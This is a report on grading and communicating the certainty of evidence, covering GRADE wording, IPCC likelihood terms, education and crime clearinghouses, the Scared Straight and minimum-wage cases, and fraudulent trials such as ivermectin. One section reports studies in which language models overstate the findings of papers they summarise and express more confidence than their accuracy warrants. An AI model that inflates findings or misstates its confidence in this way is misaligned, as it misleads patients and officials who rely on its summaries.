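*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) gives review authors sentences that state both the size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence. Cochrane has adopted this approach, according to *There is life beyond the statistical significance*. A qualifier conveys the certainty, and the verb phrase conveys the size, from "results in a large reduction" through "reduces" and "reduces slightly" to "results in little to no difference". The examples below apply this wording to the cholera and HIV reviews and treat every effect as moderate in size.

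| Certainty | Qualifier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | None | Two doses of Shanchol reduce cholera over one year |
| Moderate | "probably" or "likely" | Two doses of Shanchol probably reduce cholera over two years |
| Low | "may" or "the evidence suggests" | In people with cryptococcal meningitis, early HIV treatment may increase deaths |
| Very low | "the evidence is very uncertain" | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of early HIV treatment on cryptococcal IRIS |

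Writers choose the words for an effect's size from the best estimate and ignore the confidence interval, because its width already counts towards the certainty rating. Suppose a treatment improves quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2, and a change of 1 point matters to patients. If the certainty is low, the writer would say "the treatment may increase quality of life". Readers would not learn from this sentence that the treatment might also make quality of life worse.

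When certainty is very low, authors can also write "early treatment may increase IRIS, but the evidence is very uncertain". Unlike the wording in the table, this gives the direction of the results, so two chatbots could both follow the guidance and leave a patient with different impressions. Santesso and colleagues suggest giving the direction when the rating is close to low. The IRIS rating is at the very bottom of the scale, which favours leaving the direction out.

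The team developed the sentences in workshops with about 80 people and a survey of 110, of whom 72% were methodologists and only 13% described themselves mainly as readers of reviews. Respondents judged whether each sentence was an acceptable summary of a result, which doesn't show what a patient would understand by it. Some experts pointed out that "may" can mean "may or may not". The team had planned to revise any wording that more than 40% of respondents found unacceptable, but it kept "suggests" on the list for low certainty even though 57% had rejected it.

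*The effectiveness of interventions to disseminate the results*, a systematic review, found five studies that tested formats for summarizing reviews, including GRADE tables. The participants were health professionals, so the studies are little help in predicting how a patient would read "probably".

### How the public reads the climate panel's words

Budescu and his colleagues tested the IPCC's likelihood terms in a much larger experiment, run in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses and summarised in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. One group read the sentences as published and had the IPCC's table of terms. The other group saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

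In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority put one "very likely" statement at around 70%. Without the numbers, 27% of people read the terms as the IPCC does, and 40% did with them, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. The numbers helped most with the extreme terms. Correct readings rose from about 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". For "unlikely" and "likely", they rose from about 37% to between 43% and 48%.

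These percentages are low even for a difficult task. The range for "likely" covers about a third of the scale, so someone who picked numbers at random would be right about a third of the time. For "very likely", random picks would be right about 10% of the time. People who saw the published sentences did only slightly better than that.

Printing the numbers also helped people tell the terms apart and made readings more similar across languages. But most answers were still wrong even when the sentence included the correct range. Some participants may have given their own view of the climate instead of what the sentence meant, and one of the researchers said that people's opinions had influenced their readings. If so, clearer wording can only partly prevent misreading on a controversial subject.

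Budescu recommends always printing a range beside the term, which a chatbot could easily do. He would also redefine the terms to match ordinary usage, so that "likely" might mean 60% to 85%. His team found that ranges based on American usage fit about 40% of Australian and British answers, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. However, a wider range for "very likely" fits more answers partly because it is less informative.

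The choice between positive and negative terms may matter too. The IPCC recommends calling an improbable outcome "unlikely" instead of saying that it has "a small probability". Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* that negative terms like "unlikely" do harm.

### Two scales in one sentence

Readers of IPCC reports also have to keep likelihood apart from confidence, and authors often use both at once. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, quote a sentence on how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It contains three claims:

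- likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C, with high confidence
- extremely unlikely below 1°C, with high confidence
- very unlikely above 6°C, with medium confidence

If a chatbot shortened the third claim to "very unlikely above 6°C", a reader who knew the IPCC's rules would wrongly infer high confidence.

IPCC authors use the likelihood and confidence scales in different ways. Some treat them as interchangeable, so that "very likely" means much the same as "very high confidence". Others use a likelihood term for the result of a particular model or study and a confidence term for how far they trust that result. A chatbot can copy the words exactly without identifying which of these the authors meant.

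Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the IPCC's 2013 report on the physical science of climate change. In its summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were between low and medium, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The researchers call this tone remarkably conservative, given how strongly scientists agree that people are changing the climate. The count probably exaggerates the caution, because findings that the IPCC states as plain fact contain no such terms. Still, people who read "likely" as closer to 50% than intended will be less sure of a finding than the IPCC was.

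### Findings that grow in the summary

Language models often strengthen the claims of the papers they summarise, whereas the public tends to weaken the IPCC's claims. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. It tested the six newer models in March 2025.

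They looked for conclusions that described a whole category of people or things instead of the ones studied, changed a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into advice. For example, one paper reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety.

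Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a general conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Across the study, it nearly doubled the odds of a general conclusion. Minimizing the randomness of the output cut the odds by 76%, though ordinary chatbot users often can't change that setting. The three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

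Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70) in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The ratio of percentages is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 40% of the experts' summaries had such a conclusion, for example, about 76% of the models' summaries would. The models might also compare better with press officers and journalists, who have more reason to exaggerate than these experts.

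A broader conclusion can be justified. Peters and Chin-Yee used the original text as the standard and did not judge whether the evidence supported going further. GRADE's sentences use the present tense and describe treatments in general, so by that standard "the vaccine reduces cholera" could count as an overgeneralisation of a trial that reported fewer cases, even if several good trials supported the sentence.

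The results suggest a greater concern about scope. The broadened claims often kept a hedge such as "may" or "suggests", so a model can keep the hedge but omit which patients the claim applies to. In "Early HIV treatment may increase deaths", "may" correctly conveys low certainty. But without "in people with cryptococcal meningitis", the sentence could frighten someone with tuberculosis, for whom early treatment usually improves survival.

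### Trust in answers that admit uncertainty

One objection to graded answers is that people will skip the hedges or decide that the AI doesn't know what it is talking about. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how stated uncertainty affects trust among 301 people in the United States. Participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

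With the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, they would have trusted the correct one more about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which people couldn't see, were higher for the correct answer about 75% to 78% of the time.

Another 179 participants saw answers that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their trust fell with each step down in stated confidence. Trust also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people spot wrong answers. A chatbot that spends several paragraphs on very weak evidence might therefore make that evidence look stronger.

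Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In these, people's trust tracked the accuracy of the answers more closely, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions got no better. Most participants knew little about the subjects and went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Participants could use the hedges to judge which answers to doubt, but they didn't know enough to give better ones. A patient who gets a hedged answer can ask a doctor.

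So the first half of the objection looks too pessimistic, though these participants were paid to rate every answer and could not skip any. The second half is harder to dismiss. In this experiment, "I am not sure" did signal that the model might be wrong, and people were right to trust it less. But when a model grades evidence as weak, it may have high confidence in that grade. If readers mistake the grade for ignorance, they may switch to another chatbot that gives a firm answer.

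Respondents in Santesso and colleagues' study saw a similar danger in "we are uncertain" and preferred to say that the evidence is uncertain. That wording seems sensible for a chatbot too, especially if it gives the reason, such as there being only two small trials. But Steyvers and colleagues did not test such a phrase, so its advantage is only a reasonable guess.

Models' overconfidence is also a practical reason to take the hedge from a review and not from the model's sense of its own accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, and that they were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. Hedges based on that confidence would tend to be too weak on hard questions, where readers need them. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training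 contributes, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident ones.

### One finding in two wordings

Santesso and colleagues mention a review of whether more people have cataract surgery when they don't have to pay for it. The risk ratio was 1.94 (95% interval 1.14 to 3.31), and the certainty was low because the evidence was indirect and imprecise. A chatbot could put this in either of two ways:

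> Waiving fees increases the number of people who have cataract surgery.

> Waiving fees may increase the number of people who have cataract surgery. The best estimate is that nearly twice as many have it, but the true figure could be from 14% more to over three times as many. This evidence has low certainty because the estimate is imprecise and the studies don't closely match the question.

Readers of the first version would probably take the effect as established. GRADE reserves that wording for high-certainty evidence, and people in Steyvers and colleagues' study tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with ordinary explanations. A health official might set a budget based on that version.

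The second version should make readers more cautious, if "may" affects them at all like "I am not sure" does. Some will still read "may" as "may or may not" and conclude that nobody knows anything. The figures should help those readers, as printed ranges did in Budescu's experiment, though those ranges were for probabilities and these figures are effect sizes. The extra length could also restore some of the trust that "may" takes away.

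The official can't tell from either version how many more operations to expect. "Nearly twice as many" could mean an increase from 10 to 19 people in every 1,000, or from 200 to 388. For this reason, Santesso and colleagues advise authors to judge the size of an effect from absolute numbers. A chatbot would need the usual rate of surgery in the official's country to supply those numbers.

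## Evidence ratings in education, crime and social policy

A chatbot answering a question about schools, crime or social programmes can copy an evidence grade only if somebody has assigned one. The usual place to find one is a clearinghouse, a body that rates programmes or practices by the studies behind them. There were up to 24 clearinghouses in the United States and Europe in December 2024, according to *AI-Augmented Clearinghouse to Facilitate Evidence-Based Decision-Making and Social Spending* (Buckley, Fishbein and Wollman, 2025). Clearinghouses use different scales, so "strong evidence" on one website can mean something quite different on another.

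### How the schemes reach a rating

The What Works Clearinghouse, funded by the research arm of the US Department of Education, rates individual studies first. Version 5.0 of its handbook (What Works Clearinghouse, 2022) tells reviewers to check how researchers formed the groups, how many pupils dropped out and whether the groups were alike at the start. A randomised trial with few dropouts can earn the top rating. A trial that lost too many pupils, or a study without random assignment, can earn only the second rating, and only if the groups started at a similar level. A starting gap of up to 0.05 standard deviations is acceptable, as is one of up to 0.25 if the researchers adjust for it. Suppose that in such a study, pupils in a reading programme start with an average score of 104, the comparison pupils start with 100, and the standard deviation is 15. The gap is 0.27 standard deviations,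 so the study fails even if the researchers adjust for it.

Reviewers then rate the programme. Pollard (2022) gives the criteria for the strongest tier as positive effects from well-executed experiments at multiple sites and no overriding negative effects.

These tiers resemble those in the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, which ties some federal money to evidence. Under the law, evidence is "strong" if at least one well-designed experiment found a statistically significant benefit. "Moderate" evidence needs a quasi-experiment, in which researchers compare groups that they did not assign at random, and "promising" evidence needs a correlational study with controls for selection bias. A fourth tier covers programmes that lack such studies but have a reasoned case behind them. Nebraska Department of Education (2021) compares the legal tiers with the clearinghouse's levels, which also require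 a large sample drawn from several sites. A single trial can still be enough. GRADE's "high" describes a whole body of evidence on one outcome, so a model that treated "strong" and "high" as equivalent would overstate many education findings.

Evidence for ESSA (2026), a website that has applied the legal tiers to school programmes since 2017, introduced updated standards in June 2026. Under its earlier rules, a study that matched pupils after the programme had run could be rated no higher than "promising", however well the groups matched. The same comparison planned in advance counted as a quasi-experiment and could be rated higher. This rule is reasonable, because researchers who already have the results can choose a comparison group that makes the programme look better.

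England's Education Endowment Foundation reports the size of an effect separately from the strength of the evidence. Its Toolkit covers broad approaches, such as homework, and shows the average benefit of each in extra months of progress, the strength of the evidence as up to five padlocks, and a rating for cost. According to the Research Schools Network's *Making the most of the EEF Teaching and Learning Toolkit*, an approach with 90 or more studies starts with five padlocks and can lose some. The foundation also considers how recent the studies are, how much their results vary, and whether independent researchers carried them out. If the evidence is very weak, it doesn't give a months figure.

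An entry can have a high months figure and a low padlock rating. The Queen Rania Foundation's introduction to the Toolkit gives the example of homework, which has five additional months but only one padlock. Smaller classes add two months at a very high cost. An AI answer that reported "five months" for homework without the padlock would make one of the Toolkit's shakier entries look like one of its most impressive. *The Education Endowment Foundation Toolkit* (France, 2026) uses the example of behavioural interventions to argue that the Toolkit's way of combining existing reviews has serious flaws.

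The foundation also has a separate padlock scale for its own trials. Ratings on this scale don't depend on whether the programme worked, so a trial can earn five padlocks for showing convincingly that a programme had no effect (Education Endowment Foundation, 2019). Someone who asks a chatbot how many padlocks a tutoring programme has could get the number from either scale.

The Best Evidence Encyclopedia, another education website, combines effect size and strength of evidence in one rating. CEBC (2026), which rates child welfare programmes, lists the encyclopedia's four levels in a guide to clearinghouses. Two begin with "limited evidence of effectiveness", but one means strong evidence of modest effects and the other means weak evidence with notable effects. A model that shortened either label to "limited evidence" would omit the words that distinguish them.

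Criminologists developed the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale, which rates the design of a single study from 1 to 5. In *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)*, What Works Growth, the UK centre for local economic growth, describes how it uses the scale. Simple correlations score 1 and randomised trials score 5, but poor execution lowers the score. The centre's reviews keep only studies that could score at least 3. Under its *Quick-scoring guide for the Maryland Scientific Method Scale*, a trial needs successful randomisation, no serious problem with dropouts, and a comparison group that did not also get the treatment. One severe violation lowers the score to 4, and two or more lower it to 3.

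The UK College of Policing rates systematic reviews with a framework called EMMIE. *Introducing EMMIE* (Johnson, Tilley and Bowers, 2015) describes the framework, which is designed around five things a police force would want to know: the effect of a measure, the mechanism behind it, the conditions that moderate it, how to implement it, and its economic costs. Raters score a review from 0 to 4 on each element. A review that didn't examine costs might score well on effect and 0 on economics.

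Many of those reviews come from the Campbell Collaboration, Cochrane's counterpart in social policy. Some Campbell teams use GRADE, but Campbell doesn't rate all its conclusions on one scale. An AI answer based on a Campbell review may therefore have a careful pooled estimate to report but no evidence grade.

The table adds Top Tier Evidence, a stricter American scheme that CADRE, a network of education researchers, includes in a comparison of rating bodies.

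| Scheme | What it rates | What the top level requires |
|---|---|---|
| What Works Clearinghouse | A study, then a programme | For a programme, benefits in large experiments at several sites, with no overriding harm |
| Every Student Succeeds Act | A programme | One well-designed experiment with a significant benefit |
| Top Tier Evidence | A programme | Randomised trials with sustained benefits that can be replicated |
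| Padlocks for trials | A study | The most robust evidence one study could give, whatever the result |
| Toolkit padlocks | The evidence on an approach | At least 90 studies and no deductions |
| Maryland scale | A study | A well-executed randomised trial |
| EMMIE | A systematic review | Full marks on each of five elements |
| Campbell | The evidence on a question | No common scale |

### How often clearinghouses agree

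*How Consistently Do 13 Clearinghouses Identify Social and Behavioral Development Programs as "Evidence-Based"?* (Zheng, Wadhwa and Cook, 2022) covers the ratings of 2,525 programmes. Most of them (2,069, or 82%) had a rating from only one clearinghouse. Another 297 had ratings from exactly two, which agreed on 164 of them (55%). Agreement was much more common on programmes that didn't work than on those that did.

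The same researchers found less agreement in education. Wadhwa, Zheng and Cook (2024), in *How Consistent Are Meanings of “Evidence-Based”?*, examined the criteria of 12 clearinghouses and could compare ratings from ten, covering nearly 1,360 programmes. Sparks (2024), in *What Does ‘Evidence-Based’ Mean?*, reports that 83% of the programmes had a rating from only one clearinghouse, and that fewer than a third of the rest (around 70 of 230) had consistent ratings. In more than 80% of those cases, the clearinghouses agreed that the programme was ineffective, which would leave about a dozen that at least two clearinghouses had found effective.

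These figures don't show that more than two-thirds of all education ratings are wrong. Programmes rated by several clearinghouses are probably better known and have more studies, which gives raters more to disagree about. But most programmes have only one rating, so a model can't tell whether another body would have rated them differently.

### Why they disagree

*Discrepancies in Ratings of Behavioral Healthcare Interventions Among Evidence-Based Program Resources Websites* (Lee-Easton and Magura, 2023) compared 15 rating websites and attributed most of their disagreement to the rules they use for turning studies into a rating. Reading different studies does not seem to be the reason, since there was no relationship between the number of studies two websites had evaluated and their chance of agreeing. Websites that shared more criteria for risk of bias were slightly less likely to agree,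 although the correlation was tiny (−0.12).

Wadhwa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in education. They attribute most of the inconsistency to differences in whether a high rating requires a result to be replicated in other studies or to last.

A replication rule rejects more useless programmes, but it also rejects more good ones. Suppose a programme works, and researchers run two trials that each have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. At least one trial will detect it 96% of the time, but both will do so only 64% of the time. A clearinghouse that requires two positive trials would therefore reject more than a third of such programmes. A useless programme has about a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial in any one trial. If it were tested in ten trials, a clearinghouse that required one positive trial and ignored the other nine would approve it about 22% of the time. The What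 Works Clearinghouse limits this danger by checking for overriding negative effects, but that check does not catch programmes whose other trials simply found no effect.

Rules about lasting effects matter in education because benefits often fade. Sparks reports that clearinghouses most often required a follow-up one year after the programme, but that some accepted less. A tutoring programme that raised scores in June but had no detectable effect a year later could therefore meet some clearinghouses' rules and fail others' on the same data.

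In the conference paper *Research Clearinghouses and Standards of Evidence*, Wadhwa, Zheng and Cook found that clearinghouses have fairly uniform standards for randomised trials but vary greatly in how they treat quasi-experiments. One clearinghouse may exclude a large comparison of school districts that another counts as moderate evidence. Standards for trials also differ in one respect. EdCentral notes in its summary of the education study that clearinghouses use different tests of whether researchers carried out a trial well enough.

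The Results First database is meant to make ratings easier to compare. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Results First Clearinghouse Database User Guide* (2015) covered eight national clearinghouses and included a question about why they rate the same programme differently. The current version of the database, the Evidence-to-Impact Collaborative's *Results First Clearinghouse Database*, shows ratings from nine clearinghouses on a common colour scale. Readers don't have to learn nine sets of terms, and a model could use the database to find conflicting ratings quickly. But the top colour means one good trial at some clearinghouses and two at others, so a model would have to follow the link to the original rating before explaining it.

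### Scared Straight

Scared Straight programmes take young people who have offended or might offend to a prison, where inmates describe life inside to try to deter them. The Campbell review *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) found nine American trials that had assigned 946 young people at random or by a similar method. In the seven trials with data that the reviewers could pool, the odds of a new offence were about 1.7 times as high among participants as in the control groups, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 2.4. If 30 in every 100 young people would have offended without a visit, about 42 in every 100 would offend after one.

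The whole interval is on the side of harm, and a fixed-effect and a random-effects model give nearly the same estimate. The College of Policing's toolkit also lists these programmes as increasing crime. The weaknesses are that the trials were mostly small and that researchers ran them between 1967 and 1992. A model could answer:

> Scared Straight programmes do not reduce offending, and the evidence indicates they increase it. A Campbell review pooled seven randomised or similar trials and found participants had about 1.7 times the odds of a new offence. The UK College of Policing also rates the programmes as increasing crime. All the trials took place in the United States before 1993, so they cannot rule out a different result for a redesigned programme.

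Copying a label would have been riskier. CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's clearinghouse, rated this practice "No Effects", a category that also covered harmful effects. The accompanying description made clear that participants were more likely to offend, but a chatbot that repeated only the label would have told a school that the visits were harmless.

### Peer-Assisted Learning Strategies

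Peer-Assisted Learning Strategies is a tutoring programme in which pupils work together on reading and mathematics. By January 2024, five clearinghouses had reviewed it. Sparks describes their verdicts:

- One recommended the whole programme.
- Another found it promising.
- A third rated the subjects separately and recommended the mathematics version.
- A fourth also separated the subjects and found neither version promising.
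- A fifth rated it outcome by outcome and recommended it for some purposes but not for others.

Part of this conflict comes from asking too broad a question. The fifth clearinghouse could agree with the first about one outcome and with the fourth about another. A model should therefore ask what the school wants to improve. But that doesn't remove the conflict over mathematics, where one clearinghouse recommended the programme and another did not find it even promising. No single grade would be accurate here:

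> The rating depends on the clearinghouse and the outcome you are interested in. Five clearinghouses had reviewed the programme by January 2024. One recommended it as a whole and another called it promising. For mathematics, one recommended it and one did not find it promising. Clearinghouses often disagree because only some require replicated or lasting effects. If you name the subject and the pupils' age, this system can compare the ratings and the studies behind them.

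That is more work for the reader than "promising", but a model that reported the first rating it found would be choosing a standard of evidence for the school without telling the school. A developer could pick one clearinghouse in advance and always use it. The choice would at least be public and consistent, although a company selling tutoring programmes would obviously prefer the most lenient clearinghouse.

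### Minimum wages and employment

Whether higher minimum wages reduce employment is one of the most studied questions in economics, but no accepted scheme grades the evidence on it. Clearinghouses mostly rate programmes that a school or an agency can adopt. Governments rarely set minimum wages at random, so researchers usually compare places that raised the minimum with places that didn't. In a 1994 study, Card and Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with those in neighbouring Pennsylvania, and found no loss of jobs in New Jersey.

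The Maryland scale could rate such a study, but the rating would do little to settle the dispute. What Works Growth's *Guide to scoring evidence using the Maryland Scientific Method Scale* (2016) puts this method, difference-in-differences, at level 3. Economists on both sides use it or a similar method. They disagree mainly about which places make a fair comparison, and two studies with opposite answers to that question can both score 3.

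Reviews of the studies sound more opposed than they are. Neumark and Shirley (2022), in *Myth or Measurement*, collected the preferred estimates from American studies and found that 79% were negative, meaning that employment fell. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, examined 72 published studies and asked how large the effect was. Their measure is the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in the wages of the affected workers:

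own-wage elasticity = (% change in employment) / (% change in wage)

The median estimate was −0.13. At that value, if a higher minimum wage raises these workers' pay by 10%, their employment falls by about 1.3% and their total earnings still rise by about 8.6%. So most estimates can be negative while the typical one is small. The first review is close to a vote count, and the second reports a median that does not weight studies by precision, so neither replaces a graded synthesis.

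The Congressional Budget Office came closer to an answer with stated uncertainty in 2019, when it estimated the effect of raising the federal minimum from $7.25 to $15 by 2025. Its median estimate was a loss of 1.3 million jobs, with a two-thirds chance that the change would lie between about zero and a loss of 3.7 million. A range like that is useful to a legislator, though it applies to one proposal at one time. A model could combine these sources without inventing a grade:

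> No recognised body has graded the evidence on this question. Most American estimates suggest that higher minimum wages reduce employment, but the typical estimated effect is small. Across 72 published studies, the median estimate is about 1.3% fewer jobs among affected workers when their pay rises by 10%. Economists still dispute which places make a fair comparison. The effects of large increases are harder to predict. In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a $15 federal minimum could eliminate anywhere from almost no jobs to 3.7 million.

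Surveys of economists are a possible substitute. In 2013, the University of Chicago's IGM panel asked leading economists whether a federal minimum wage of $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find a job. About 34% agreed, 32% disagreed and 24% were uncertain. In 2015, the panel was asked whether a gradual rise to $15 by 2020 would substantially reduce employment among low-wage workers. About 26% agreed, 24% disagreed and 38% were uncertain.

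A model could cite the surveys as evidence that economists disagree, but they are much less useful for estimating the size of the effect. Two economists who both expect 1.3% fewer jobs could give opposite answers because only one considers that "noticeable". The panel's distinguished economists come from many fields, and most don't study minimum wages. A survey gives a clearer signal when nearly everyone agrees. In 2012, for example, 81% of the panel rejected a claim that rent control had improved affordable housing, and 2% accepted it. Even then, the survey only records opinions, with no search, no appraisal of studies and no reasons that a reader could check.

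### Gaps that an answer inherits

A programme may be missing from a clearinghouse because reviewers have rejected it, have it in a queue or have never looked at it. Bridgespan's *The What Works Marketplace* reports that users often can't see which of these is true. Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development declines to certify more than 90% of the interventions it reviews, according to its *Programs That Have Not Met Blueprints Criteria*. It now rates these as well and describes the common problems that disqualified them. A model that searched only the certified list would treat a failed programme and an unexamined one alike.

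Ratings can also stay public after a clearinghouse stops updating them. *Clearinghouse Standards of Evidence on the Transparency, Openness, and Reproducibility* examined ten US federal clearinghouses as of October 2020 and found that three had stopped reviewing new evidence but still had public ratings. The government had suspended another, the National Registry of Effective Prevention Programs, in 2018, mainly because of concerns about its methods and a change in priorities.

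The cuts went further in February 2025, when the Department of Education abruptly cancelled many contracts of the Institute of Education Sciences, which funds the What Works Clearinghouse. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, counted 89 contracts worth $881 million. The government also dismissed experienced staff who had run clearinghouses and produced evidence standards. The What Works Clearinghouse was especially vulnerable because it relied on contractors, even for its handbook, which the American Institutes for Research wrote. Before the cuts, the institute had been exploring continually updated reviews.

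Buckley and colleagues warn that when reviews stop, people who buy programmes fall back on marketing claims or outdated reviews. A chatbot with web search would have the same two kinds of source. It might retrieve a What Works Clearinghouse rating from before the cuts and present it in 2026 without mentioning that nobody may have looked for newer trials.

Other bodies have continued to publish. Evidence for ESSA issued a new edition of its standards in August 2026, and CEBC published its guide in January. Britain's What Works Network, which the government launched in 2013, includes a local growth centre called What Works Growth. In September the centre released a self-assessment tool, *Use of evaluation maturity matrix* (2026). None of these bodies can simply replace the federal clearinghouse, because each covers different subjects and applies different rules.

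Buckley and colleagues propose using AI to fill some of the gaps. Software would monitor for new studies and help extract their data, and a chatbot trained on the contents of clearinghouses would help communities choose a programme. Their example is Blueprints, which is also listed among the paper's affiliations. The monitoring software could shorten the delay between a trial and its rating. The chatbot would make existing ratings easier to find, but if it were trained on several clearinghouses, its training data would include conflicting ratings, so it would need to keep track of which clearinghouse gave each one.

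## Fraudulent and retracted studies in reviews and in AI answers

Rating schemes in medicine and social policy start from what researchers report about their own studies. Most researchers report honestly, but some invent patients, copy data or make errors so serious that the results mean nothing. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) calls such studies "problematic", Cochrane's term for studies that raise "serious questions about the trustworthiness of the data or findings", whether the cause is fraud or an honest mistake. Journals retract some of these studies, often years later, and never retract others.

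### Why ordinary appraisal misses invented data

A reviewer who assesses risk of bias judges the method as reported. Randomisation can count as low risk if, for example, a central telephone service issued each assignment. Somebody who invents a trial can claim that this happened, and also that the assessors were blinded, nobody dropped out and the analysis followed the registered plan. The trial would then be rated low risk in all five domains of RoB 2.

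Invented data can even raise a GRADE rating. A fabricator can avoid a deduction for imprecision by copying rows in a spreadsheet to add patients. If the invented result is close to the results of genuine studies, it will narrow the pooled confidence interval without creating inconsistency.

Wilkinson and colleagues note that risk-of-bias tools are not designed to detect problematic studies and do not appear to succeed at it. The epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz told ScienceAlert that meta-analysis depends almost entirely on trust, because reviewers assume that nobody commits fraud and have no step for catching it.

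### Ivermectin for COVID-19

Some doctors gave COVID-19 patients ivermectin, a drug used to treat parasites. One of the largest early trials, by Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt, reported that the drug cut deaths by more than 90%. The trial had appeared only as a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, but several teams pooled its data with data from other trials.

Lawrence, a master's student, had to analyse the paper for his thesis. According to Cosmos, he guessed the access code for the raw data and found patients who had died before the study began. The published averages could not have shown those deaths. Research Square, the site that hosted the preprint, withdrew it on 14 July 2021 after receiving evidence of plagiarism and of anomalies in the data.

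One meta-analysis that included the trial had just appeared in print. Its lead author offered to retract it and write a detailed account of what had gone wrong, the journal's editor recalls in a blog post for NEJM (2022). The new paper, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), shows how the result for deaths changed as the team removed the suspect trial and then the weaker ones.

| Trials in the analysis | Risk ratio for death (95% interval) |
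|---|---|
| The Elgazzar trial alone | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.35) |
| All the others | 0.62 (0.39 to 0.99) |
| The others, without those at high risk of bias | 0.90 (0.57 to 1.42) |
| Only those at low risk of bias | 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66) |

In a rough fixed-effect calculation from the first two rows, adding the Elgazzar trial to the others gives a ratio of about 0.51, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.79. The trial would carry only about a tenth of the weight, but it would turn a borderline result into an apparently firm one. After the team removed it, the remaining benefit disappeared only when they also dropped trials with ordinary flaws, so conventional appraisal accounted for much of the correction.

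The evidence grades also gave some warning. *Ivermectin under scrutiny* lists early reviews that found fewer deaths with ivermectin but rated the quality of the evidence very low. Cruciani and colleagues' *Correction* explains that they had included the Elgazzar trial without knowing of its withdrawal, and had rated the certainty low or very low because most of the trials were at risk of bias. A chatbot that passed on those grades would have given its users fair warning, even without any information about the fraud. The low grades were partly luck, since trials with better-written methods sections would have received higher ones.

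*Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, a companion analysis, rates the Elgazzar trial's risk of bias as "potential fraud", which is outside the usual scale. The other three trials have ordinary ratings such as "high risk".

Bero writes in *Stamp out fake clinical data by working together* that a Cochrane team took several steps to exclude fraudulent studies from its 2021 review, and found that ivermectin had not been shown to work. Later trials support that conclusion. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a 2026 meta-analysis, gives a risk ratio for death of 0.94 (0.74 to 1.20) among hospital patients and 0.88 (0.55 to 1.42) among outpatients.

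### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

The ivermectin case was unusual mainly because people noticed so quickly. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, the first study of the VITALITY project, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how far retracted trials have spread through medical reviews. They traced the papers that cited 1,330 retracted randomised trials from the Retraction Watch database and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of the trials.

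The team reproduced 3,902 meta-analyses from these reviews, then reran each one without the retracted trials. The percentages below take into account that one trial or review can affect many meta-analyses.

| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% (6.8 to 10.1) |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% (14.2 to 17.9) |
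| Both of these | 3.9% (2.5 to 5.2) |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% (13.5 to 17.9) |

These figures describe only meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial, which are a small part of the literature. In these, the median share of retracted trials was one in six, and in 5% of them every trial had been retracted. The odds that the effect would change direction were 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses of ten trials as in those of 20 or more.

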